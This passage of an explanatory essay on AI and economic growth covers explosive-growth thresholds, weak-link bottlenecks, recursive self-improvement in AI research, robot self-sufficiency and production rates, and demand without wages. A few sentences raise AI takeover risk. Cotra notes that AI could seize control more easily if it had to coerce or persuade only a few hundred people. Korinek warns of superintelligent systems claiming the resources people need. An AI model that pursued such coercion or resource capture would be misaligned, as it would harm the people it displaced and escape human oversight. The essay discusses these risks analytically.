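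| All research, but production needs labour and extra machines can partly replace it, with capital's share of income at one third | Above 0.67 |
| All research and production, with land and other natural resources earning 5% of income | Above 0.05 |

Bloom's estimate of one third is too low in the first two cases and several times higher than necessary in the last. A model that lets firms substitute machines for land this easily may be too optimistic over a very long period, since the supply of land is fixed. But resources earn less than 5% of income today, which suggests they wouldn't stop an acceleration at its start.

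The ratio also differs by field and by who does the research. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of about three fifths, adjusted for the decline in researchers' average ability as more people join the profession. AI could avoid this decline because a laboratory can run many copies of its best system. Estimates for AI software are above one. The figure for semiconductors is about five if chip research received no help from discoveries in other fields, which is doubtful because chip makers have used advances in chemistry, optics and software.

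Research might also have a speed limit that more machines can't remove. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, a million more researchers may do little to shorten the sequence. Commercial risk is another limit, because a company might not spend ten years' profit developing an engine if a rival's AI could make it obsolete next month.

Restrepo reaches a different result when he adds automated science to his model. If ideas are as hard to find as Bloom estimates, output grows one third faster than compute, but growth doesn't accelerate because he assumes compute grows at a constant rate. Trammell and Korinek let the economy spend its higher output on more machines, and this feedback can make growth accelerate. The difference comes less from what they assume AI can do than from whether they let a richer economy expand its computing capacity at an increasing rate.

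### The 13% threshold

Growth is explosive if its rate keeps rising so quickly that, in theory, output would become infinite within a finite time. A real economy would run into physical limits first, but it could grow extraordinarily fast before then.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several sectors in which progress in one speeds up progress in the others. Better software makes AI researchers more productive, better chips let companies run more of them, and higher output pays for more research in both fields. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

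In their column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate that growth becomes explosive once AI does just 13% of the tasks in every sector, research included. Their calculation uses only the labour share, the returns to research and the share of tasks that AI does. Doing 8% of tasks would be enough to double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much towards explosive growth as automating a task in making final goods.

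The threshold is so low mainly because of an assumption called Cobb–Douglas production, under which the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly one. More of what AI does can then always make up for a shortage of what people do. Suppose AI does 13% of tasks and produces a hundred times as much of them, while people do the rest as before. With an elasticity of one, output rises by 82%, and a millionfold increase in AI's work would raise it about sixfold. With an elasticity of one half, output can never rise by more than 15%.

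So the 13% threshold applies only to an economy in which no human task is essential, and statisticians couldn't use a survey of AI use to tell whether a real economy had reached it. Davidson and colleagues say that bottlenecks from essential human tasks are important. They add that growth just above the threshold could take many decades to explode, and that growth could still become explosive despite bottlenecks if AI learned new tasks fast enough.

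In one of their simulations, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. This simulation also leaves out bottlenecks. It is useful mainly for showing how much growth in the model can come from automating a few research fields, since people still do 95% of the tasks in the other sectors.

### Weak links

The main objection to forecasts of explosive growth is that an economy's weakest link limits its output. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2019) developed an influential version of this argument. In their model, as Trammell and Korinek explain, there are many complementary tasks. Machines can do some of them, and workers move to the rest.

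The next table uses an elasticity of one half and assumes unlimited machines. It compares the most the economy could produce with what it would produce if people did everything.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Highest possible output |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 90% | 100 |
| 99% | 10,000 |
| All | No limit |

With 99% of tasks automated, this economy would be vastly richer than it used to be. But it would still produce nothing if people stopped working, so its wealth would not show that growth had stopped depending on human labour.

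The ceiling quadruples each time the number of remaining tasks halves. If machines learned to do 1% of the remaining tasks each year, the ceiling would rise by about 2% a year, close to the growth of income per person in rich countries since the Industrial Revolution. If they learned 10% a year, it would rise by 23% a year. Growth can therefore be very fast despite weak links, as long as AI keeps removing them.

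Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue that the links would slow growth before this happened. According to Davidson and colleagues, growth would slow because each additional AI worker adds less when the economy already has a great many and still needs people for other tasks. The two sides therefore disagree more about the pace than about the mechanism. Which side is right would depend on how quickly AI learns the hardest remaining tasks, which is what surveys and benchmarks reveal least about.

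New tasks could also keep appearing. There were no web developers in 1950, and AI might create jobs that people do better. Trammell and Korinek reply that people have a limited set of physical and mental abilities, so machines that had all of them could do the new jobs too. This seems right about ability, but a law could still reserve a job for people, and worshippers might insist on a human priest.

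Tasks that AI does poorly or can't do can also hold back research. Benjamin Jones (2025), in a paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, argues that AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Suppose researchers do their tasks one after another. If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast, a project takes 28% of its former time. If AI does that same share a thousand times as fast, the project still takes about 20%. But if AI does 95% of the work at the original tenfold speed, the time falls to 14.5%.

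*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies this distinction to AI research. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it produces from a given amount of compute. In simpler models, the two are interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. That seems implausible, and if adding students can't make up for a skill they all lack, adding AI agents probably can't either.

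Software offers an empirical test of weak links. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. A release also requires people to decide what to build, review the code, fix faults and support users. If AI speeds up only the coding, these other tasks limit the growth in releases.

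The result fits the weak-link argument but doesn't establish it. Suppose a release needs coding and other work, and AI makes 2.8 times as much coding available. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is one half, releases rise by 30% when coding has a weight of about 36%. Even unlimited coding could then raise releases by no more than 56%. With an elasticity of one, the same 30% rise implies a weight of about 25%, and more coding could keep raising releases without limit.

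The predictions of these two explanations would differ more as coding increased. At ten times the original amount, releases would be 48% higher in the weak-link case and 80% higher in the other. The comparison is rough because 180% is the largest increase in coding, and the programmers who achieved it may not be the ones whose releases rose by 30%. Developers may also be putting more improvements into each release, or firms may not yet have reorganised the work around AI. A later study of the same firms could help show whether the limit is lasting or the firms are still adjusting.

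### Checking as the last human task

Checking AI's work could remain essential after AI has learned to do everything else. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Catalini, Hui and Wu, compares the cost of getting a machine to do a task with the cost of having a person check the result. Because computing gets cheaper while people's time stays limited, Catalini and colleagues expect the amount of work AI can do to grow faster than the amount people can check.

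If a company's engineers have time to check 80,000 designs a year, the company gets at most 80,000 checked designs, whether AI agents produce 100,000 or 100 million. The engineers set the limit, as the building inspectors did in the housing economy.

Catalini and colleagues think this explains why people adopted AI for chat, pictures and short pieces of code first, since they could judge the results in seconds. This is plausible, though early models also did these things well. A bridge or a ten-year investment plan takes much longer to judge, and by the time a fault appears, the agent may have produced thousands of similar plans.

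The supply of human checkers might even shrink. Engineers learn to recognise bad designs partly by working on simple designs early in their careers. If AI does all the simple designs, fewer people will get that practice. Experienced engineers may also help train AI with what they know, which would reduce demand for new engineers.

A company can save its checkers time by having them inspect only a sample, as factories do with screws. If mistakes are common and each does little harm, checking one design in a thousand may be enough to show whether the system works. Sampling is much less useful when a single mistake could kill someone, or when one fault affects every copy of a product. The company could also have AI do the checking. Catalini and colleagues warn that the AI checker may miss the same mistakes as the AI that did the work, which is the problem Bertalanič and Fortuna found with groups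 of AI copies.

The need for human checking depends partly on the task. Programs such as Lean can already check mathematical proofs, but nothing similar exists for many other kinds of work. Nobody has shown that this gap in AI's current abilities must last. If AI learned to inspect bridges more reliably than engineers, human checking would remain essential only where a law or a customer required it.

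Whether growth stops depending on human labour also depends on what counts as output. A company that skips the checks may sell more designs next year, and national statistics will record those sales as growth. If many companies did this, much of the growth would be what Catalini and colleagues call "counterfeit utility". Growth in useful things might then still depend on human labour, even though recorded growth no longer would.

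### Feedback in AI research

AI research could be the first field to stop depending on human labour, because it is mostly software. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes much the same loop as Karnofsky did, in which AI systems that do research build better AI and so add to their own workforce. Other technologies have loops too. Computer chips, for example, help engineers design the next chips. A loop leads to acceleration only if each round adds enough to the next.

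Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure its strength by multiplying three quantities:

1. the percentage by which algorithms improve when research effort rises by 1%,
2. the percentage by which research effort, including work by AI, rises when AI capabilities increase by 1%,
3. the percentage by which AI capabilities increase when algorithms improve by 1%.

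The first is a long-run figure that allows for ideas getting harder to find. If the product is above one, algorithms improve faster and faster even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing stay constant, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. If it is below one, progress slows without more people or chips.

To estimate the product, they measured capabilities with Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculated that the loop would be strong enough only if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on how much faster AI engineers reportedly work with these systems, the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. So the loop doesn't yet seem strong enough, though they see evidence that it is getting stronger.

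A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress. At 9% instead of 15%, its strength is about 0.6. If it stayed there, the same equations imply that algorithms would in the long run improve about two and a half times as fast as without the loop. Sustaining that pace would still require a growing supply of people or computing, so progress would be fast but still depend on human labour.

The estimate of 9% is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues call it a rough calculation, and engineers' reports of their own speed may be wrong. Published estimates of how much more efficient algorithms become each year range from about 1.5 times to ten times. There are no public data on how much computing AI companies use to run AI as a researcher. The difference between 9% and 15% is small compared with these uncertainties.

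Experiments may be the main bottleneck in this loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development computing in 2024 for the final training of its models, and most of the rest for experiments. A company could make much faster progress with the same chips if AI researchers had better ideas and so needed fewer experiments. But if every idea needs a large test, having ten times as many AI researchers would mostly lengthen the queue for chips. One study of which case is closer to the truth was inconclusive.

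The loop might also work for only part of AI research. Suppose half the cost of training a model comes from a process that AI can improve and half from one it can't. Even if AI made the first process free, the total cost would only halve. Some methods are close to their limit. A program that uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think short spurts of progress are likely, each ending when the part that AI can't improve starts to hold back the rest.

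AI could also get better at AI research without getting much better at other work. A system might become very good at speeding up programs, where a computer can measure every improvement, and still be a mediocre manager or nurse. Cunningham and colleagues show that progress in algorithms could then accelerate while economic growth did not. This is another reason why automating AI research would not prove that the whole economy can grow without workers.

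The research organisation Forethought is more optimistic about acceleration. Its paper *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* considers three feedback loops separately, assuming that AI already does the research. It gives about a 50% chance that better software alone would sustain accelerating progress, 65% for better chip technology alone, and 80% for producing more chips, the loop that needs the most physical work. These are judgements based on qualitative arguments, so their order is more informative than the exact percentages.

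National statistics show no such acceleration yet. The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that machines were becoming able to drive growth without more labour, such as rapidly rising growth and a sharply rising share of investment in information technology. Trammell and Korinek write that he did not find them, and that extending his analysis to 2025 gives the same result. But if acceleration began inside AI companies, these statistics might show little until it was well under way. Figures on how much of these companies' research is done by AI, and how much computing power they use to run it, would give an earlier sign.

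## Whether AI and robots could sustain their own production

AI systems that did all the research on AI would still depend on people for chips, electricity and buildings. In a January 2026 essay, Cotra described what it would take for AI to be self-sufficient, meaning that it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely even if every human died. She thinks this might be possible within five years, and more likely than not within ten.

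The journalist Timothy B. Lee sees less than a 10% chance that AI and robots could sustain their own production within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. Cotra and Lee compare their reasons in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026). Lee wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary intellectual abilities within ten years, so he and Cotra disagree mostly about the physical world.

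### What the machines would have to do

The most urgent job would be repair, because the chips stop when power plants, transformers or cooling systems break down. To grow, the AI systems could at first rewrite their software to fit more copies on the same chips. Once no more copies would fit, they would need more hardware. Robots would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, print circuits on the wafers with lithography machines, and build data centres and power stations for the finished chips.

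Over longer periods, the AI systems would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and protect themselves against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can knock out power grids. Cotra expects this to require science well beyond what people know.

Self-sufficiency is a much stricter condition than growth without human labour in one firm or sector, because every sector in this chain would have to reach what Cotra calls adequacy. But the AI systems would not need hospitals, restaurants or schools, so they could become self-sufficient while people still did a lot of work for one another.

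The robots would also have to be in place. If AI could run robots that repair power plants but people still did the repairs, the AI systems might lose power without those people before they could build enough robots. Cotra doubts that this delay in deploying robots would last more than a couple of years, because AI companies would be in a hurry to automate and could take over the work of slow suppliers.

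### Brains or bodies

Factories already make humanoid robots by the thousand, but most aren't very useful. Cotra thinks the main reason is the software that controls them, as it was with self-driving cars. Lee thinks the bodies are far behind too. A human hand has a great many touch sensors and moves very precisely. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, he says, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force.

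Letting a person control the robot can help separate the two explanations. In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this on real two-armed robots with 18 tasks, including plugging in a charger, hanging up mugs and packing a backpack. They trained ten AI control programs on 100 demonstrations of each task. The best program succeeded in 12.8% of its 180 trials, while skilled people controlling the same arms remotely succeeded every time.

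So the limit on these tasks was the software, not the arms. But people had demonstrated every task with these arms, so the test could not show which jobs need a better hand.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives examples from outside the laboratory. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have performed surgery and built underwater structures through machines. Amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

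Touch may matter less than Lee thinks, even for finer work. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of hard tasks says he expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensors. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence did both using only cameras. However, Rivière and Denain (2026) report in *Where Autonomy Works* that the company's robots averaged about 52% reliability on these tasks, took about five times as long as a person to use a key, and had not been shown to open other locks.

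This evidence favours Cotra's view that better software would let today's robot hardware do much more. It is less clear that progress in language models will provide that software. When Anthropic had language models supervise a program that controls a robot arm, newer models were better at detecting when a movement would fail. The arm still did worse with supervision than without it, except on tasks that the program couldn't do by itself.

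### Robots that break down

Lee's argument about durability is harder to answer. A human body can work for decades in all sorts of conditions, and a cut finger heals. Even a skilful robot may not be worth having if its elbow motor wears out after a week.

Binder calculates that a 30,000-dollar robot pays for itself in six weeks if it works around the clock and replaces labour that costs 30 dollars an hour. If the robot took two and a half times as long as a person to do the same work, it would do 12 dollars' worth an hour, or about 2,000 dollars' worth a week. If its weekly repairs cost more than that, it would never pay for itself. In a self-sufficient economy, other robots would have to do the repairs, so frequent breakdowns would leave few robots free for other work.

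Manufacturers already have trouble making robots reliable. La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica* reports that Elon Musk called reliability a central obstacle for Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot.

### What robots could do in late 2026

Robots do best where people have arranged the surroundings for them. According to Rivière and Denain, robots were already delivering food in several cities and picking thousands of kinds of objects in warehouses in early 2026. But they had managed only some of the steps in assembling flat-pack furniture, and a person still had to drive the screws.

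Robots do much worse when their surroundings change. In Chen and colleagues' simulated tests, the best program overall lost 93% of its score on one group of tasks when the lighting, clutter and objects varied. In the simulations of *X2Real* (2026), one program's success rate fell from 53.9% to 34.3% in unfamiliar conditions, and programs hardly ever managed to drive a screw or plug in a charger. None of the programs in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) scored above 30% on any task, and programs with different designs tended to fail in the same ways. Self-sufficient robots would constantly have to handle unfamiliar situations, because burst pipes and collapsed tunnels usually differ from one case to the next.

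The company Figure reports better results. It says its robots completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, where they tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). A version trained without the company's data on human behaviour completed 9%. Figure chose the tasks itself, and Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, reports that Stanford's AI Index found robots failing about 88% of household tasks. But if Figure's comparison of the two versions is accurate, a lack of training data limited its robots more than their hands did.

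The useful output of humanoid robots in factories is still small. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes about fifteen humanoids that load parts at a Chinese maker of wheel bearings. They succeed more than 98% of the time but take 35 to 40 seconds per part, while a skilled worker takes about 15. In a year, they handled just over 60,000 parts, which the skilled worker could do in about 250 hours, or a little over six working weeks. If nearly 2% of attempts fail, a robot needs help about once every half-hour of work.

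### Scattered tasks and slow adoption

Lee expects machines to take over 95% to 99% of the work in many jobs and leave the rest to people. A specialised robot bolted to a factory floor is often cheaper and more durable than a humanoid, as long as someone carries parts to it and repairs it. The remaining tasks are scattered across the world, such as climbing a telephone pole to replace a cable, squeezing through a crawl space to connect another, or being at a particular mine in Chile when its machines need help.

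Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn most of these tasks together, much as language models learned programming, conversation and essay writing at around the same time. The tests in unfamiliar conditions suggest that robots are still far from this, though language models also did poorly for years before improving quickly.

Even robots that work can take a long time to spread. Six years before the debate, Lee visited a university where Starship's wheeled delivery robots were bringing people lunch, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Because the hardware already worked, Lee suspects that repairs, human support and thin profit margins slowed their spread.

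Ten years ago, Waymo's self-driving software handled about 99% of situations correctly, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. Lee thinks the technology now basically works, but Waymo will still need years to build enough cars and get permission to run them.

These are good reasons to doubt a forecast based on demonstrations, but they are weaker evidence about chip factories, where automation could be far more profitable than in lunch delivery.

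### Chip factories without their staff

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault, and much of this is the unwritten knowledge behind Polanyi's paradox. AI systems could face the same problem if the people they worked with were gone.

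Cotra gives two replies. AI systems may have gained this knowledge while the workers were still there, because companies could profit from training AI to do those jobs. Or the systems may have become so good at learning that they could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Her reply about training is plausible for the chip factories, because AI companies want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply. But Lee isn't sure that a shortage of workers limits output. He expects the factories have already automated most routine tasks and need people mainly to fix machines. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, points out that companies have less incentive to automate many of the suppliers further up the chain. A missing valve could stop a factory even if AI could do all the work inside it.

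Learning by trial and error would take time, because an advanced chip typically spends two to three months in the factory. AI systems could run many trials at once, but their existing chips would gradually wear out. If those chips lasted ten years and restarting production took twenty, the AI systems would lose their computers before they could replace them. They might avoid this by making chips with older, simpler designs. But all of this depends on AI learning well on the job, which current models still do poorly.

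### How long it would take to make enough robots

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The research firm Omdia counted over 13,000 shipped (Fortune, 2026). For the first half of 2026, TechNode (2026) reports about 19,100 shipped, up from 5,100 a year earlier, while *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors* (City News Service) cites a count of nearly 25,000. Tesla started early production in October on a line designed to make a million humanoids a year. Musk estimates that reaching this rate will take a year or longer (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*).

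Lee said a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. The number is rising rapidly, but many of the robots may not be doing useful work. Counterpoint Research puts over 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 in entertainment, research and data collection. TechNode puts over 70% in industrial and commercial uses. The categories may overlap, since hiring out dancing robots is both entertainment and a commercial use. Some industrial buyers are still cautious. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) describes a warehouse plan that would take four years and depends on successful trials.

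If factories make 10,000 humanoids a year and double their output every year, they will reach 100 million a year in about 13.3 years, because a 10,000-fold increase takes log₂(10,000), or about 13.3, doublings. The table shows how long this takes at other growth rates and from a starting output of 60,000 a year, the projection for 2026 that TechNode reports.

| Output doubles every | Years from 10,000 to 100 million a year | Years from 60,000 to 100 million a year |
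|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| 9 months | 10 | 8 |
| 1 year | 13.3 | 10.7 |
| 2 years | 26.6 | 21.4 |
| 8 years | 106 | 86 |

Between 2022 and 2025, output of humanoid robots doubled about every six months, while output of robotic arms, a much older product, doubled about every eight years. Denain and Rivière think the humanoid trend is probably unusual, because production started from a tiny number and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing.

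A shortage of parts could also slow production. Humanoids need high-precision reducers, which are gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slower, stronger one. The world makes about three million reducers of one important type each year, and a humanoid uses about six, so the supply is enough for 500,000 humanoids a year if nobody else buys any. More dexterous hands would require more reducers, so manufacturers might have to choose between making robots more dexterous and making more robots.

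Denain and Rivière also consider what would happen if robots became extremely useful and demand rose sharply at the end of 2027. They think factories could clearly reach a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. New factories take six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and usually two years or more elsewhere. These figures assume that people run the expansion, so robots that helped build more robots could eventually speed it up.

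Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies. If annual output doubled every year from 60,000 in 2026, factories would have made over 100 million robots by the end of 2036. The number still working would depend on how long each robot lasted. Once output reached 100 million a year, only about two million robots would be working at any time if each lasted a week, but nearly 200 million would be if each lasted five years.

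Production speed explains only part of the disagreement. Lee allows 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the necessary human abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. Presumably, most of the 50 years in his median forecast would be spent inventing that prototype.

### How fast automated industry could double

Robots would also need mines, power stations and factories to work in. Binder estimates the fastest rate at which all of these could grow together by reinvesting what they make. He starts with the 2017 input-output tables for the United States, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and replaces the workers with robots and chips.

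He finds that it could double its physical output roughly every year, or in well under two years if he includes construction time. If it reinvested only half of its output, that output would double every 20 months. Today's economy grows far more slowly, partly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces and partly because building many more factories would be pointless without workers to staff them.

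Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) similarly estimates that fully automated industry could copy itself about once a year with current physical technology. It estimates that microscopic machines might eventually do so in days or weeks. Cotra also thinks superintelligent AI could bypass humanoid robots by inventing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Bacteria show that something so small can reproduce from common elements, but nobody knows how to design such machines to run an industrial economy. Lee thinks developing them might take decades.

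A doubling time of one year would apply only after machines could run every industry. The tables record what a chip factory buys but not what its staff know, so they can't show whether AI could run the factory without those staff. Even if AI became able to run every industry tomorrow, the change would take time. In Binder's simulation of this case, total production takes several years to double because the economy starts with very few autonomous robots.

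### Energy, materials and chips

The electricity supply would be one of the slower parts to expand. In Binder's simulation, it takes about four years to double after AGI arrives, then two more to double again. The robots themselves would need fairly little. If 100 million robots each used 500 watts around the clock, they would need 50 gigawatts, less than 2% of the world's electricity. The factories, mines and data centres would probably need much more. In the model by Growiec and colleagues, this kind of shortage of physical capital limits output even when AI can do all the thinking.

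Binder expects cheap oil to run out after the economy has grown severalfold. Coal and gas could last much longer, but burning them would damage the climate. An economy that relied on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years than one to double. He thinks minerals would matter less, because mining makes up only about 1% of output and could become far more expensive without slowing growth much. His calculation leaves out the rising cost of extraction as the best deposits run out, so it is more reliable for the first few doublings than for later ones.

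Chips may be a tighter limit at first. Robots and the AI systems that direct them need chips, and Cotra expects demand to outgrow TSMC's production within a year or two. Binder finds that even a tenfold increase in the cost of chips and robots would barely affect the growth rate, because they are a small part of total output. But this holds only if more money can buy more chips. If only a few thousand specialists knew how to get a new factory working, paying ten times as much would not immediately produce more specialists.

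### AI directing a small human workforce

AI could run an economy well before it became self-sufficient if people still did the physical work. Workers would wear cameras and earpieces, and AI would tell them exactly what to do, so they would need little training. Lee thinks this may be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people would refuse. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that human workers directed by AI could increase physical output about tenfold within a few years.

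Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people such an economy would need. Cotra suggests that a few thousand might be enough alongside millions of robots. Lee first guesses tens of millions, then says he doesn't know whether the number is in the millions or the hundreds of millions. He is confident that thousands would be too few, because the remaining tasks are so scattered.

An economy can need many workers even if each site needs only one person at a time. Suppose it has 100,000 mines, power stations, ports and factories, and each needs one person there at all times. Covering one post day and night takes about five people, so the economy needs about half a million workers. It would need fewer if workers could travel between sites and problems could wait for them to arrive.

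Binder thinks the last human tasks would limit growth less than people expect, because workers who had lost their other jobs could do them. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. At one doubling a year, this would take a little over four years. He expects AI would probably have learned the remaining tasks by then. But his calculation assumes that workers could go wherever the tasks were, which Lee doubts.

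Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee agrees. Cotra wants researchers to map the whole supply chain, from power plants to TSMC, and track how many people it still needs. She is particularly concerned about AI taking over the world, which would be easier if AI had to coerce or persuade only a few hundred people instead of a million.

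## Who would buy the output and who would own it

If machines ran the mines, factories and power stations almost without people, most people would lose their wages, and wages pay for most of what households buy. Growth models of AI usually assume that whatever machines can produce will find a buyer. O'Reilly questions this assumption in *AI and the Next Economy*, asking who the customers will be if a large share of people suddenly lose their jobs.

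### When automation could shrink the economy

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Imas works out when a lack of customers could make output fall. He starts with an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for 10 owners. When machines take over the fishing, the workers all pick coconuts and can afford more fish. When machines pick the coconuts too, the workers earn nothing. Each owner still wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day, so the machines supply 200 items even though they could supply 10,000.

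In his simplest model, firms produce only what people buy and nobody invests. Output is

*Y* = *b* / (1 − *m*),

where *b* is spending that doesn't depend on income and *m* is the part of each extra dollar that people spend. Workers spend 90 cents of it and owners 20 cents. With a labour share of 60%, *m* is 0.62, so if *b* is 38, output is 100. Imas then supposes that AI cuts the labour share to 5% and prices by 30%. People already have most of what they want, so *b* rises only to 40. Since *m* falls to 0.235, output drops to about 52.

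How far the labour share must fall before output shrinks depends on how much more people buy when prices drop:

| Rise in spending that doesn't depend on income | Output shrinks if the labour share falls below |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| 5%, as in Imas's example | 57% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 6% |

In the example, a drop of only three percentage points in the labour share would be enough. The American labour share has fallen by more than that since 2000 while output kept growing, so the model without investment is too pessimistic about real economies.

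Imas therefore adds investment, which makes up 15% of output before AI. To keep output at 100 after the labour share collapses, firms would have to invest more than half of it. Normally, surplus savings lower interest rates until firms borrow them. But if rates can't fall far enough, or firms expect no customers for what new machines would make, output drops to about 37. Firms then need fewer machines, and the economy stays poor although it could produce far more.

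So output falls only if income goes mostly to owners, the owners don't want to buy much more, investment fails to absorb what they save, and governments do nothing about it. Imas doubts that all four will happen together, because people keep finding new things to want, as they did with air conditioning and foreign travel, and voters would probably demand help before the economy shrank by half. He still expects weak demand to slow growth.

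Wages might not disappear. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* notes that some goods are valuable partly because people make them. Even if a robot could play the cello perfectly, some listeners would still pay to hear a person play.

Imas also describes a model by Benzell and colleagues, *Robots Are Us*, in which output falls because people save too little. Young people save part of their wages, and their savings pay for the economy's machines. As old software accumulates, firms need fewer new programmers, so wages and savings fall. In a simulation with a saving rate of 20%, national income first rises by 7.8%, then falls to 4.2% below its starting level. With a rate of 85%, automation leaves people permanently better off. In Imas's own model, by contrast, the economy has more savings than firms will use.

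### Firms and machines as customers

Firms are buyers in an economy, as households are. They buy energy, computing, parts and repairs from one another, and the mathematician John von Neumann showed how far an economy could grow on such purchases. Here is an example with two goods, robots and solar arrays, which both wear out after a year.

| Factory | Uses up in a year | Makes in a year |
|---|---|---|
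| Robot factory | 2 robots and 5 arrays | 10 robots |
| Array factory | 6 robots and 3 arrays | 10 arrays |

Together, the factories use up eight robots and eight arrays and make ten of each. If they put everything back into production, they make 12.5 of each the next year, so the economy grows by 25% a year.

The factories can also buy from each other. Suppose a robot sells for $10,000 and an array for $12,000. The robot factory turns $80,000 of inputs into $100,000 of robots, and the array factory turns $96,000 of inputs into $120,000 of arrays, so both earn 25% on their inputs. To expand, the robot factory buys 6.25 arrays for $75,000 and the array factory buys 7.5 robots for the same amount, without any household buying anything.

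The rate of return equals the growth rate in this example. In *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, von Neumann (1945) proved that, under his assumptions, the two rates are equal for any number of goods and production methods. The shared rate is also the fastest at which the whole economy could expand. He assumed that doubling all inputs doubles output, that labour and natural resources never run short, and that all income beyond the necessities of life goes back into production. Workers appear in his model only through the necessities they use up, much as machines use up fuel, so replacing them with robots doesn't change the mathematics.

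This answers the claim that an economy without wages can't have customers, but it doesn't show that anyone would keep such an economy going. The robot factory's owner will expand only if they expect the array factory to buy more robots next year, and the array factory's owner has the same worry. If both owners expect a slump, both cut back and cause one, much as in Imas's model. A single owner of both factories could avoid this by planning their growth together.

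The owners also need a reason to reinvest. They might want to consume more later, or to have more power or a bigger army than a rival. Even if nearly all owners were satisfied with what they had, a few ambitious ones could keep the economy growing. If the owners of 1% of the capital doubled it every year and the other owners' capital stayed the same, the first group would own more than half of all capital in under seven years, provided they could get the land, ore and energy. Imas's requirement that firms invest over half of output is less extreme than it sounds, since China has invested more than 40% of its output for many years.

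Economists were considering machines as customers before today's language models existed. In *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, Korinek (2018) proposed a framework that treats people and machines symmetrically. Both supply work, and people use food while machines use electricity and spare parts. In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, Korinek (2019) imagined a visitor from another galaxy trying to work out whether people control the little black boxes they constantly check or the boxes control them.

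Korinek's main concern, according to UVA Darden's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, was that superintelligent entities might claim so many scarce resources that ordinary people would not have enough to live on. In a later talk on the economics of transformative AI, he argued that an economy could be "of the machines, by the machines, and for the machines".

People might buy far more from machines than machines buy from people. Guests on the Dwarkesh Podcast discussed an economy in which people pay one another for personal services but also buy automated goods. Machines have no use for a coffee made by a human barista, so they would spend little on human services. People could keep buying automated goods only if they received money from the machine economy another way, such as dividends or rent.

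*Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) describes a game in which two people and an AI agent each buy a service whenever they have a unit of money. The AI provides the better service, but it buys only from itself, so money that people pay it never returns to them. In one equilibrium, the two people therefore do best to keep buying from each other. Keeping money among people would be much harder in a city of a million. A baker who hired a human carpenter would rarely get the money back, because the carpenter could spend it at an automated bakery.

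### Owning a shrinking share

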